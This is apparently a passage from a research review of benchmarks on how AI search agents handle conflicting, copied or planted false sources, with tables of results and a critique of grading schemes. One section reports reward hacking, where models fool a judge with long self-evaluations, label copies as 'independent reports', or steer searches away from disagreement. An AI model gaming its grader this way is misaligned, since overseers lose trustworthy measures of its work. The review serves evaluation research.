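In one of the paper's examples, a model makes a reasonable choice but gets no credit for matching the reference answer. The question is how 677TT, a variant of the gene MTHFR, relates to colorectal cancer. The reviewers' reference answer is that it increases the risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that it reduces the risk, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) and a review from the supplied abstracts.

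The wider literature mostly supports Gemini. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Analysis of Methylenetetrahydrofolate Reductase (MTHFR) C677T polymorphism*, pooled 100 studies with 39,702 patients and 55,718 controls. The odds of colorectal cancer were 11% lower in people with the 677TT variant than in people with the common form of the gene, but among Indian participants the odds were 67% higher with the variant. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the link*, also found a lower risk in Asian and mixed populations and a higher one in Indian groups. If ancestry explains the difference, the studies don't really conflict, and neither conclusion is right for everyone.

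The reviewers judged only a few abstracts, so their answer may have been defensible on that evidence. The algorithm that nominated the answer may also have contributed, because it gives every original study a starting strength of at least 0.65, while a review gets at most 0.64 even in the most prestigious journal. If a meta-analysis counts as a review, it starts with a lower strength than any study it pools.

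Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that alternative interpretations can have partial support in highly contentious conflicts, and that abstracts leave out experimental and statistical details found in the full papers. A specialist would often use those details to decide between two studies.

The grader adds further uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded all the answers, including its own, and had also powered the agent that proposed the labels and candidate answers. To check its grading, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash grade 400 of the same answers without seeing the first grades or which model had written each answer. The two graders agreed 90.5% of the time on whether an answer matched the reference. On the 144 answers about substantive conflicts, though, DeepSeek passed 21 (14.6%) and Gemini passed 34 (23.6%). Both pass rates are far below those for other evidence states, so the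 drop on substantive conflicts is real, but its exact size depends on the grader.

Medical reviewers can also handle unexplained conflict by lowering their stated certainty. Many use GRADE, a system that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The Italian paediatric societies' *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* list unexplained differences between study results among the grounds for the rating. In *Head-to-Head Comparison of Muscle Energy Technique and Joint Mobilization on Pain Improvement*, a review of neck pain treatments, the reviewers lowered one rating by two levels because effects pointed in opposite directions and further analysis didn't explain why.

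GRADE lets a reviewer choose a side by giving a best estimate despite a low rating, but it also lets the reviewer conclude that the effect is uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) treats this second conclusion as a possible right answer. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that assesses medical evidence. The model receives the underlying studies and chooses among five answers: the outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment, the effect is uncertain, or there isn't enough data.

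The 24 models that Polzak and colleagues tested did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to commit to a more definite one. Zhang and colleagues instead found models that hedged when they should have committed. The models in MedEvidence are older, which may explain some of the difference, but the answer format may matter as much. Models writing free text can list both sides, which isn't possible when they have to pick one of five labels. It is therefore too early to conclude from either benchmark that language models are generally too cautious or too confident about conflicting studies.

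### Conflicts with an answer from outside

A benchmark can avoid some disputes over the reference answer by taking it from evidence outside the conflicting documents. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) does this with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" The questions and web pages come from a series of public evaluations of health misinformation in search results. Experts had set the right answer to each question using separate scientific evidence. The researchers paired pages that supported that answer with pages that contradicted it to make 920 items.

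They asked each question with no documents, with only the correct page, with only the incorrect page, and with both pages in either order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran the same five conditions on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and also measured confidence. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | Meditron3-8B, a medical model | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of Han and colleagues' six models |
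|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 82.4 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Correct page only | 97.5 | 91.1 | 70.0 | 91.6 |
| Incorrect page only | 64.5 | 60.8 | 37.8 | 42.5 |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 94.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 | 82.5 |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 81.1 | 79.8 | 54.4 | 71.4 |

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would score higher than the six models' average of 71.4% when the incorrect page came first. As in ConflictingQA, the models could answer only yes or no.

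In Han and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second, with a probability that rounded to 100% both times. The evidence was the same, so the model can't have chosen by weighing it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues collected only one answer per question in each setting, so some of the choices in their benchmark, including those that matched the reviewers, might also have depended on the order of the abstracts.

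The size of the order effect varies with the set-up. In the HealthContradict experiment, Meditron3-8B was almost equally accurate in either order, but Han and colleagues found a 7.2-point gap for the same model on the same items. They wrapped each prompt in the model's chat format, which may explain why their result differed.

The cholesterol question also shows that having an outside answer doesn't guarantee that the pages clearly contradict each other. The "correct" page claims that exercise raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. The "incorrect" page says that exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol, and a careful reader could accept both pages.

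Confidence gave only a weak warning of the conflict. When Han and colleagues added an incorrect page before the correct one, average accuracy fell by 20 points but average confidence fell by only 6. They therefore tried a score that combines the model's confidence *c* with a separate estimate *r* of the risk that the answer is confidently wrong:

*s* = 0.5*c* − 0.5*r*

The system answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the rest. An answer with 95% confidence and a 60% risk scores 0.175, while one with 80% confidence and a 10% risk scores 0.35, so the system would answer the latter question first. When the incorrect page came first and the system aimed to answer only a quarter of the questions, its accuracy on those was 14.4 points higher on average than with confidence alone.

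This gain may not carry over to real searches. Han and colleagues trained a separate risk estimator for each arrangement of the pages, but in a real search it is unknown whether the correct page came first. The estimators also used the question's content. Because the 920 items repeat 81 questions, a random split would put most questions in both the training and the test data, and the estimators could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong without detecting any conflict between the pages.

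## CSEG-Bench: checking whether sources are independent and conflicts acknowledged

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, by Haochen Zhao and colleagues at Peking University and Tencent, gives an example in which four runs of a search agent all reach the correct answer, "1945", but the evidence behind it differs in quality. An agent could get the year from memory, from three websites that copied one encyclopedia, or from two records that different people made at the time. It could also have ignored a page that gives another year. A grader that only compares the answer with a reference answer gives all four runs the same score.

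Their scheme, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), grades the use of evidence instead. The grader reads the question, the pages the agent retrieved, the answer and its citations, but has no reference answer. A well-sourced answer can therefore earn full marks and still be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using CSEG alongside a check that the answer is correct. CSEG-Bench, published with the scheme in October 2026, tests how well language models grade answers with it.

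### Six layers and seven labels

The grader works down a decision tree and stops at the first failure. An answer that passes every layer it reaches gets label 7.

| Layer | What the grader checks | Label for failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | The main claim cites a retrieved page on the right topic | 1 |
| 2. Several sources | At least two cited pages support the claim | 2 |
| 3. Independence | The cited pages have at least two evidence roots | 3 |
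| 4. Conflict | If the retrieved pages conflict, the answer acknowledges it | 4 |
| 5. Consensus (if the pages agree) | The answer keeps the limits and conditions stated in the sources | 5 |
| 5. Attribution (if they conflict) | The answer states which source takes which position | 5 |
| 6. Adjudication (conflicts only) | The answer weighs the sources soundly or explains why it can't | 6 |

For layer 3, the grader traces each cited page to its evidence root. Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, as do two channels of one organisation, but two reporters who cover the same event through separate interviews count as independent. Zhao and colleagues call it "false corroboration" when several cited pages trace back to too few roots. DeepWeb-Bench's published protocol has no comparable test.

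Layer 4 depends on what counts as a substantive conflict. The grading instructions include:

- direct contradictions, such as one page reporting that a drug has approval and another that it doesn't
- significant differences in numbers or dates
- disagreements over definitions
- clearly opposing conclusions

Complementary information and differences in detail or wording don't count as conflicts. The instructions set no numerical threshold, so the grader has to decide whether 100 and 108 differ significantly.

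At layer 6, an agent can pass either by naming the source it trusts more and giving a good reason, such as the source's authority or date, or by explaining that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter and naming what is missing. CONFLICTS rejects the first kind of answer for opposing research findings, and the biomedical benchmark rejects the second.

### Tracing a conflict to its label

One example in the grading instructions has a letter from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving "Drug Y" for early-stage disease, and an older health blog reporting that the drug has no approval yet. Suppose that the agent also retrieved a news story based on the reporter's own interviews, which confirms the approval. Four possible answers would get these labels:

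| Answer | Pages cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has approval | FDA letter | 2 |
| The drug has approval | FDA letter and news story | 4, conflict missed |
| Information online is inconsistent, but the drug seems to have approval | All three | 5, no attribution |
| The FDA letter confirms approval. The blog reports none, but it is older and less authoritative | All three | 7 |

Neither of the first two answers mentions the blog, but only the second gets label 4, for a missed conflict. The first fails an earlier check because it cites only one page. Counting the answers with label 4 therefore understates how often an agent fails to mention a disagreement.

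The second answer is also correct, and many users would prefer it to the longer one. CONFLICTS would treat the blog as outdated information, which an answer may leave out. CSEG penalises the omission even when the disagreement has an easy explanation.

The tree gives no clear result for a conflict with only one source on each side, like the one between the American and Chinese trade figures. If the grader takes the American figure as the main claim, an answer that reports both figures has only one supporting source and fails at layer 2. If the grader takes the disagreement itself as the main claim, both agencies support it and the answer can continue. The instructions don't specify which reading is correct.

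### Should a missed conflict score higher than false corroboration?

An answer that misses a conflict gets label 4, one point more than the label 3 given to an answer that cites copies of one source. This order follows the sequence of checks, and it makes some sense because an answer with label 4 has at least two independent sources. An answer with label 3 has only one evidence root and may also have missed a conflict, because the grader stops before checking for one.

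But a missed conflict can do more harm than duplicated sources. An answer that cites three copies of an accurate company filing exaggerates its support, but the reader still gets the right number. An answer that cites two independent trials to show that a drug is safe, but omits a third that found serious harm, gets a higher label from CSEG, even though it could lead someone to take a dangerous drug.

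The order of the labels also matters for training, because a model can move from label 3 to label 4 by citing an independent page without telling the reader about the conflict. Scoring independence and disagreement separately would remove the need to rank one failure above the other.

### An audit of Tencent's search assistant

Zhao and colleagues applied the tree to 256 runs of Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. Every run had already passed the service's answer check.

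| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict missed | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict acknowledged but poorly attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
| Consistent sources summarised inaccurately | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources weighed poorly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer, consistent sources | 80 | 31.3% |
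| Passed every layer, conflicting sources | 5 | 2.0% |

The 12.5% figure understates how often Yuanbao missed conflicts. Only 144 runs reached layer 4, and 54 of those had conflicting sources. Yuanbao missed the conflict in 32 of the 54 (59%) and passed every layer in five (9%). When the sources were consistent, it passed every layer in 80 of 90 runs (89%), so the overall pass rate of 33.2% comes almost entirely from questions where the sources agreed.

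False corroboration was the most common failure, which is unsurprising given how much content on the web is copied. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were outside the sample.

The 85 runs with one evidence root may not all be mistakes by the agent, because some facts, such as XPeng's delivery count, may have no second root to cite. The audit counts don't separate these cases from those where the agent could have cited a second root but didn't. The data are also mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so other assistants might have a different mix of failures.

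### Building 1,160 test items

Natural runs contain few examples of an agent acknowledging a conflict and then handling it well or badly, and the audit had only 22. When Zhao and colleagues generated a larger set of answers with the open model Qwen3-8B, they got 2,636 examples for layer 1 but only 72 for conflict attribution.

The researchers therefore modified real Yuanbao runs from people who had consented to research use of their data. For each run, they identified the main claim and grouped the supporting pages by evidence root. If the item needed a second independent source or a contradiction that the run lacked, they added pages to supply it. They then rewrote the answer to follow one of nine paths through the tree, such as missing a conflict or acknowledging it without saying which sources held which position.

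Added pages can reveal the right label if they look different from real ones. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, page length and the absence of web clutter found 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues then matched the format of each added page to the real pages around it, placed it at a random position and added the same number of pages to every item. Where an item didn't need a new source or contradiction, they used filler pages that didn't address the main claim. After these changes, the rule found none of the added pages.

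The evaluation set started with 1,856 items. One model rescored each item to check that it followed the intended path, and two others had to reproduce the whole path independently. Human experts then decided which items to keep, using the models' judgements as evidence. The final benchmark has 1,160 items, or 62.5% of the original set.

This screening makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the hardest examples, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A grader's accuracy on CSEG-Bench may therefore overstate its accuracy on ordinary runs. The human check is also less independent because the experts saw the models' verdicts when they checked the items.

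Among models without special training, GLM-5.3-Flash was the most accurate, choosing the exact label for 86.6% of items. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 38.3%, but training on constructed examples raised this to 83.9%. More reasoning didn't always help, and the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 59.6% at low effort to 50.1% at high effort.

### What training on the labels changed

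Zhao and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-4B grader as a reward model to train Qwen3-8B. The grader scored Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and Qwen3-8B learned to write answers that scored higher. It received a fixed set of retrieved pages for each question and learned only to write the answer, with no further searches. A separate, stronger model graded its answers to 512 questions before and after training.

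| Label | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2, one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4, conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5, poor summary or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| 6, poor adjudication | 20 | 33 |
| 7, full pass | 25 | 50 |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

The share of full passes doubled from 4.9% to 9.8%. The improvement doesn't depend on the disputed order of labels 3 and 4, because swapping them in both columns leaves the gain at about 1.36 points.

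Much of the gain came from more answers citing sources at all. Among answers that passed layer 1, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If that average had stayed at 3.88, the increase in answers passing layer 1 would still have raised the overall mean to about 3.77, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

The results are weaker evidence that training improved conflict handling. More answers missed a conflict after training (110 compared with 63), partly because more of them reached layer 4. Among the answers that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell from 39% to 35%, and the share that passed fully barely changed, from 15.5% to 15.8%. These percentages compare different sets of questions, and the results don't separate full passes on consistent sources from those on conflicting ones. Overall, the results suggest that training improved the model's citing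 of independent sources more than its handling of disagreement.

### Can a model game the reward?

Training on a model's judgements can also reward an agent for exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as

*J* = *r* + *B* + *ε*

where *r* is the true quality of the answer, *B* is the effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is random error. Training can raise *J* by increasing *B* without improving the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Under CSEG, a model might describe two copies as "independent reports" and hope that the grader believes it.

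The retrieved pages limit how high an honest answer can score. If they all trace back to one root, an accurate grader should never give an answer a label above layer 3. A higher label would mean that the answer had misled the grader or that the grader had miscounted the roots. Zhao and colleagues define an "honest ceiling" split of the data but report no results for it. An appendix mentions a reward-hacking check that uses the grader's list of roots, but the results section doesn't include one. About a third of the answers still had label 3 after training. It would be reassuring if many of these had reached the highest label their sources allowed, but the published figures don't show whether they had.

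Using a different model for the final evaluation makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B had merely learned the quirks of its own grader. But both graders follow the same decision tree, so a loophole in the rules would work on both.

CSEG-Bench may have a loophole for invented conflicts. Layer 4 has verdicts for treating consistent sources as consistent, acknowledging a real conflict and missing a real conflict, but none for reporting a conflict where the sources agree. A grader might send such an answer to the consensus check, which penalises unnecessary uncertainty, or might mistake the invented conflict for a real one. Earlier experiments with WikiContradict and CONFLICTS found that models do invent conflicts.

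A more serious problem could arise if developers used the reward to train an agent's searches as well as its answers. CSEG judges an answer against the pages the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds the opposing evidence can still get a full pass. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the related point that citations can be accurate even when the evidence retrieved is unrepresentative. Yuanbao passed every layer far more often when its sources agreed, so an agent could raise its score by learning to search in ways that avoid disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' experiment didn't create this incentive because the pages were fixed.

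### Can model graders recognise copies?

To assign CSEG's most common failure label, a grader must notice that apparently separate pages share an origin. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models detect shared origins when they write answers. The researchers invented claims, such as the founding date of a fictional town, and gave each model five pages that all depended on one weak source. In one case, the source was an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing.

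Seven of the twelve models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%, while still accepting 79% to 100% of similar claims with independent support. But when the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, only the citations between pages revealed the shared origin, and just three models reliably noticed the difference. The others had probably relied on how untrustworthy the original source sounded.

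Asking about independence in a separate step helps, which supports CSEG's layered design. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to three.

Newer models also fail to apply what they recognise about which studies are independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used medical papers, including two from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and one from a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent study in all ten attempts. When separately asked to combine the evidence, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with two other treatments. In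 two later comparisons, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none.

Rewritten copies are harder to detect. Under CSEG's instructions, graders look for matching passages, numbers and quotations, as well as explicit credit to another source. Metales and colleagues found that a text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals but none of the articles that language models had reworded. A program that compared names and numbers caught most of the reworded articles, but only 17% of the real articles that two human labellers had traced to a shared source, because journalists often add details. A language model can also identify copies from credits such as "according to the company", but only if the copy includes them.

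The opposite mistake is to give too little weight to reports that share a source but contain some new information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If each pair of sources has error correlation *ρ*, then *k* of them are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent sources. Three perfect copies (*ρ* = 1) are worth one source, while three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. Layer 3 requires a yes-or-no decision, so it can't represent the extra half.

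Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, but the instruction made their probability estimates worse when reports from the same source had independent errors. CSEG avoids part of this problem by counting a follow-up analysis as independent if it adds its own verification, though the grader still has to decide how much new verification is enough.

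### One-sided and overconfident answers in public products

An audit of finished answers can detect some failures without tracing evidence roots. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues used browser scripts to put 303 questions to public search and research products, with results as of 27 August 2025. Experts in various fields contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on contentious issues. These questions often favoured one side, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels.

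For each debate question, GPT-5 labelled every statement in the answer as agreeing with the question's premise, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed. A one-sided answer also counted as overconfident if GPT-5 gave its language the highest of five confidence ratings. The table shows both rates as percentages of the debate questions.

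| Product or mode | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 51.6 | 19.4 |
| Bing Copilot search | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Perplexity search | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90.4 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 search | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| You.com ARI | 0.0 | Not applicable |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 |
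| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1 | 11.2 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research modes, which run longer searches and write longer reports, reduce overconfidence but remain one-sided. For example, nearly all of Copilot's Think Deeper answers gave only one side, but none used the most confident language. A reader of such an answer may sense some doubt without learning the opposing argument. The lower overconfidence might not come from deep research itself, though, because GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored almost the same as its Deep Research mode.

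The products may also have been following the wording of the question. GPT-5 Deep Research argued for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it should not. Each response answers the question as asked, but a user who asked only one of the questions would get a misleading picture of the debate.

The one-sidedness measure is lenient because a single opposing sentence is enough for a long answer to count as balanced. Its accuracy is also uncertain. GPT-5's confidence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 on 100 answers, and its judgements of whether sources supported statements correlated with human judgements at 0.62 on 100 checks. Venkit and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements for sorting statements into for and against.

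DeepTRACE and CSEG also reward different uses of sources. DeepTRACE's "source necessity" score is the share of listed sources needed to support all the supported statements in an answer. If one page already supports every statement, adding a second page that confirms them lowers the score, whether the second page is independent or a copy of the first. Under CSEG, an independent page could move the answer from label 2 to label 7, while a copy would move it only to label 3.

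## The Synthetic Web: what one planted false source does to accuracy and confidence

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave search agents the same questions with and without one prominent false article, then compared the agents' accuracy, searches and stated confidence. Unlike an audit of finished answers, this comparison shows what the agents would have done if their sources had agreed. Shah and Ozgur published the study in March and have since revised it.

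### An invented web

On the real web, search results change from day to day, nobody has a complete list of which pages are right, and a model may answer from memory regardless of what it reads. Shah and Ozgur avoided these problems by having GPT-5 invent four worlds, each with its own laws, organisations and websites. The worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 sites, with a record of which claims are true. The researchers also asked GPT-5 every question four times without tools and dropped those it got right at least twice, leaving 587.

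One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law for deploying an AI agent in financial markets without a licence. At least four articles give the right answer, $2.5 million per violation. In the adversarial condition, the first result of the agent's first search is a false article that gives $8.7 million. The true articles are still available directly below it.

The agents could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. Their prompt warned that some articles might contain errors or fabrications and told them to cross-reference sources when possible. They had to give a short answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation. Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times in each condition, for 70,440 runs in total, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers.

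Shah and Ozgur have a version of each question without the planted article, so they can compare an agent's searching and confidence with and without it. Labelled real disagreements don't allow this comparison. The conflict is always present in a divergent DeepWeb-Bench cell, so it is unclear whether it made an agent search more or become less confident. Shah and Ozgur's benchmark also has many more cases with a false source than CONFLICTS, which has only five.

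The standard condition already contains conflicting sources, since about 43% of the sites have low credibility and the worlds include false claims by design. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more false article in the most visible position, rather than comparing sources that agree with sources that disagree.

### Accuracy and search effort

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with the planted article |
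|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 lost the most percentage points, but GPT-4o lost the largest share of its right answers (86%, compared with 72% for GPT-5 and 65% for o3). The two smallest models got almost nothing right with or without the planted article, so their results don't show its effect. Oddly, o4-mini did much worse than the older o1, possibly because of how o4-mini worked with the test software.

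The planted false source did not lead to a general increase in searching, though an agent that noticed the contradiction might be expected to look for more evidence and faced no penalty for doing so. The average number of tool calls was nearly the same in the two conditions, at 6.45 and 6.61, far below the limit of 100 rounds. These averages could hide differences between runs, because agents that searched longer might offset others that stopped at the first article.

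People did much better, scoring 98% in the standard condition and 93% with the planted article on a sample of 50 questions from one world. Shah and Ozgur present this only as evidence that the questions are answerable. The scores probably overstate the human advantage, because the same person apparently saw each question in both conditions and might have remembered the answer. The 93% is also impossible for 50 answers marked right or wrong, since 46 right answers would be 92% and 47 would be 94%.

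### Expected calibration error

To measure whether confidence matched accuracy, Shah and Ozgur used the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also uses ECE as its main measure. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

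Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

Suppose that an agent answers ten questions, giving 90% confidence for five and 60% for the other five. A planted article then causes it to get more of them wrong, but its confidence stays the same:

| Stated confidence | Right before | Gap before | Right after | Gap after |
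|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 of 5 | 0.3 | 1 of 5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 3 of 5 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15 before and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 after.

An agent can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. GPT-5 could have had an ECE of zero in the adversarial condition by giving its accuracy there, 18.2%, as its confidence in every answer, but readers couldn't have used those scores to decide which answers to trust.

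ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Models tend to give the same few confidence values, such as 95 and 100, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 bins could shift GPT-5.2's ECE on one test by about 13%. That is too small to explain the changes in the Synthetic Web results, where GPT-5's ECE more than doubled.

### Whether confidence fell

In the worked example, the agent's average confidence is 75% both before and after, which equals its accuracy plus its ECE (0.60 + 0.15 before, 0.20 + 0.55 after). The two are equal whenever the agent isn't underconfident in any bin. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is higher than its average confidence. The last two columns below use this sum to estimate the confidence of the four models that could do the task.

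| Model | ECE, standard | ECE, planted article | Estimated confidence, standard | Estimated confidence, planted article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.298 | 0.641 | 95% | 82% |
| o3 | 0.192 | 0.479 | 68% | 65% |
| o1 | 0.344 | 0.646 | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.513 | 0.726 | 79% | 76% |

By this estimate, GPT-5's confidence fell by about 13 points while its accuracy fell by 47. The other three models' confidence barely changed. GPT-5 may therefore have responded to the contradiction in some runs, but its confidence stayed far too high for a user to tell that more than four in five of its answers were wrong.

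In the standard condition, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.243, which is better than GPT-5's 0.298, because its stated confidence averaged only about 25%. It still got almost every question wrong.

As in DeepWeb-Bench, the answer format makes it hard to tell whether agents disclosed the conflict. The grader compares a single answer field with the reference answer. An agent that answered $8.7 million but explained that several other articles gave $2.5 million would get the same zero as one that didn't mention them. Shah and Ozgur's accuracy results therefore measure only which source an agent sided with.

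### Did the agents see both sides?

An agent that never came across the true figure couldn't report a conflict. Shah and Ozgur give example trajectories but don't count the runs in which an agent read both sides. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o mainly failed to look further, while GPT-5 failed to weigh evidence it already had.

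GPT-4o had a clue that sources disagreed, because the false article mentions and dismisses the $2.5 million figure. Even without finding a second source, the agent could have told the reader that two figures were in circulation, or checked the other one.

*DRNOISE* (2026) reports counts from a similar experiment with newer models. Each of its 100 questions has two sets of records from which an agent can work out the answer, though no single record states it. The researchers ran every question with and without one false document that directly states a wrong answer.

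| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

When the false document was present, GPT-5.4 retrieved it and at least one truthful record in all 100 runs. But it found a complete set of records in only 16 runs, compared with 45 without the false document, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5.

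An agent can retrieve a truthful record without seeing a contradiction. For example, a delivery log might be needed to work out which supplier met all its deadlines, but that log alone may be compatible with the false document's answer. Of the 68 questions on which GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the planted one, it had retrieved a complete set of records for only 10. Many of these failures could therefore have happened before the agent had enough evidence to recognise the conflict.

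GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when the researchers supplied all the records in the prompt. It answered every question correctly without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. In the search version, a general instruction to verify what it found raised accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Two instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67% and 64%. These instructions nearly reveal how the benchmark works, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary questions.

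In *DRNOISE*, the false answer is also easier to reach, because an agent can copy it but has to work out the true one. Accuracy rose from 12% to 63% when one set of records was replaced with a report that stated the true answer directly. The Synthetic Web example is fairer in this respect, since at least four articles state the right figure.

### What a planted falsehood can't test

In both experiments, one side is always wrong, so the best response is to find the right answer. An agent that presented the two penalties as equally credible would mislead the reader. Neither experiment shows how an agent would handle the American and Chinese trade figures, where both sides have a legitimate basis. An agent trained on planted falsehoods might learn to reject any source that disagrees with the majority, which would lead it astray when most websites have copied the same mistake.

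Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models relied too heavily on the first search result, a tendency they call positional anchoring. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the planted article was always first. A false article in fifth place might have done as much damage, and a harmless article in first place would have been a useful control.

The worlds are also more uniform than the real web. GPT-5 wrote them and was one of the models tested on them, so its results might partly reflect how it reads text in its own style. Real websites have reputations, authors and publication histories that an agent can check, but models have no prior knowledge of the sites in an invented world. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The *DRNOISE* results suggest that the basic weakness continued into 2026, although they don't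 cover the strongest models at the end of that year.

### Why searching might raise confidence

The drop in confidence may be small because searching itself makes models more confident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: without tools, prompted to use a tool, and trained to use the tool. For factual questions the tool was a search engine, and for mathematics it was a program that runs Python code. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups.

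| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

After training, search raised confidence in wrong answers by 7 to 11 points, while running code lowered it by 8 to 10. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Code that fails often produces an error message, but a search engine usually returns results even when none answer the question. They suggest that the agent then treats the search itself as due diligence.

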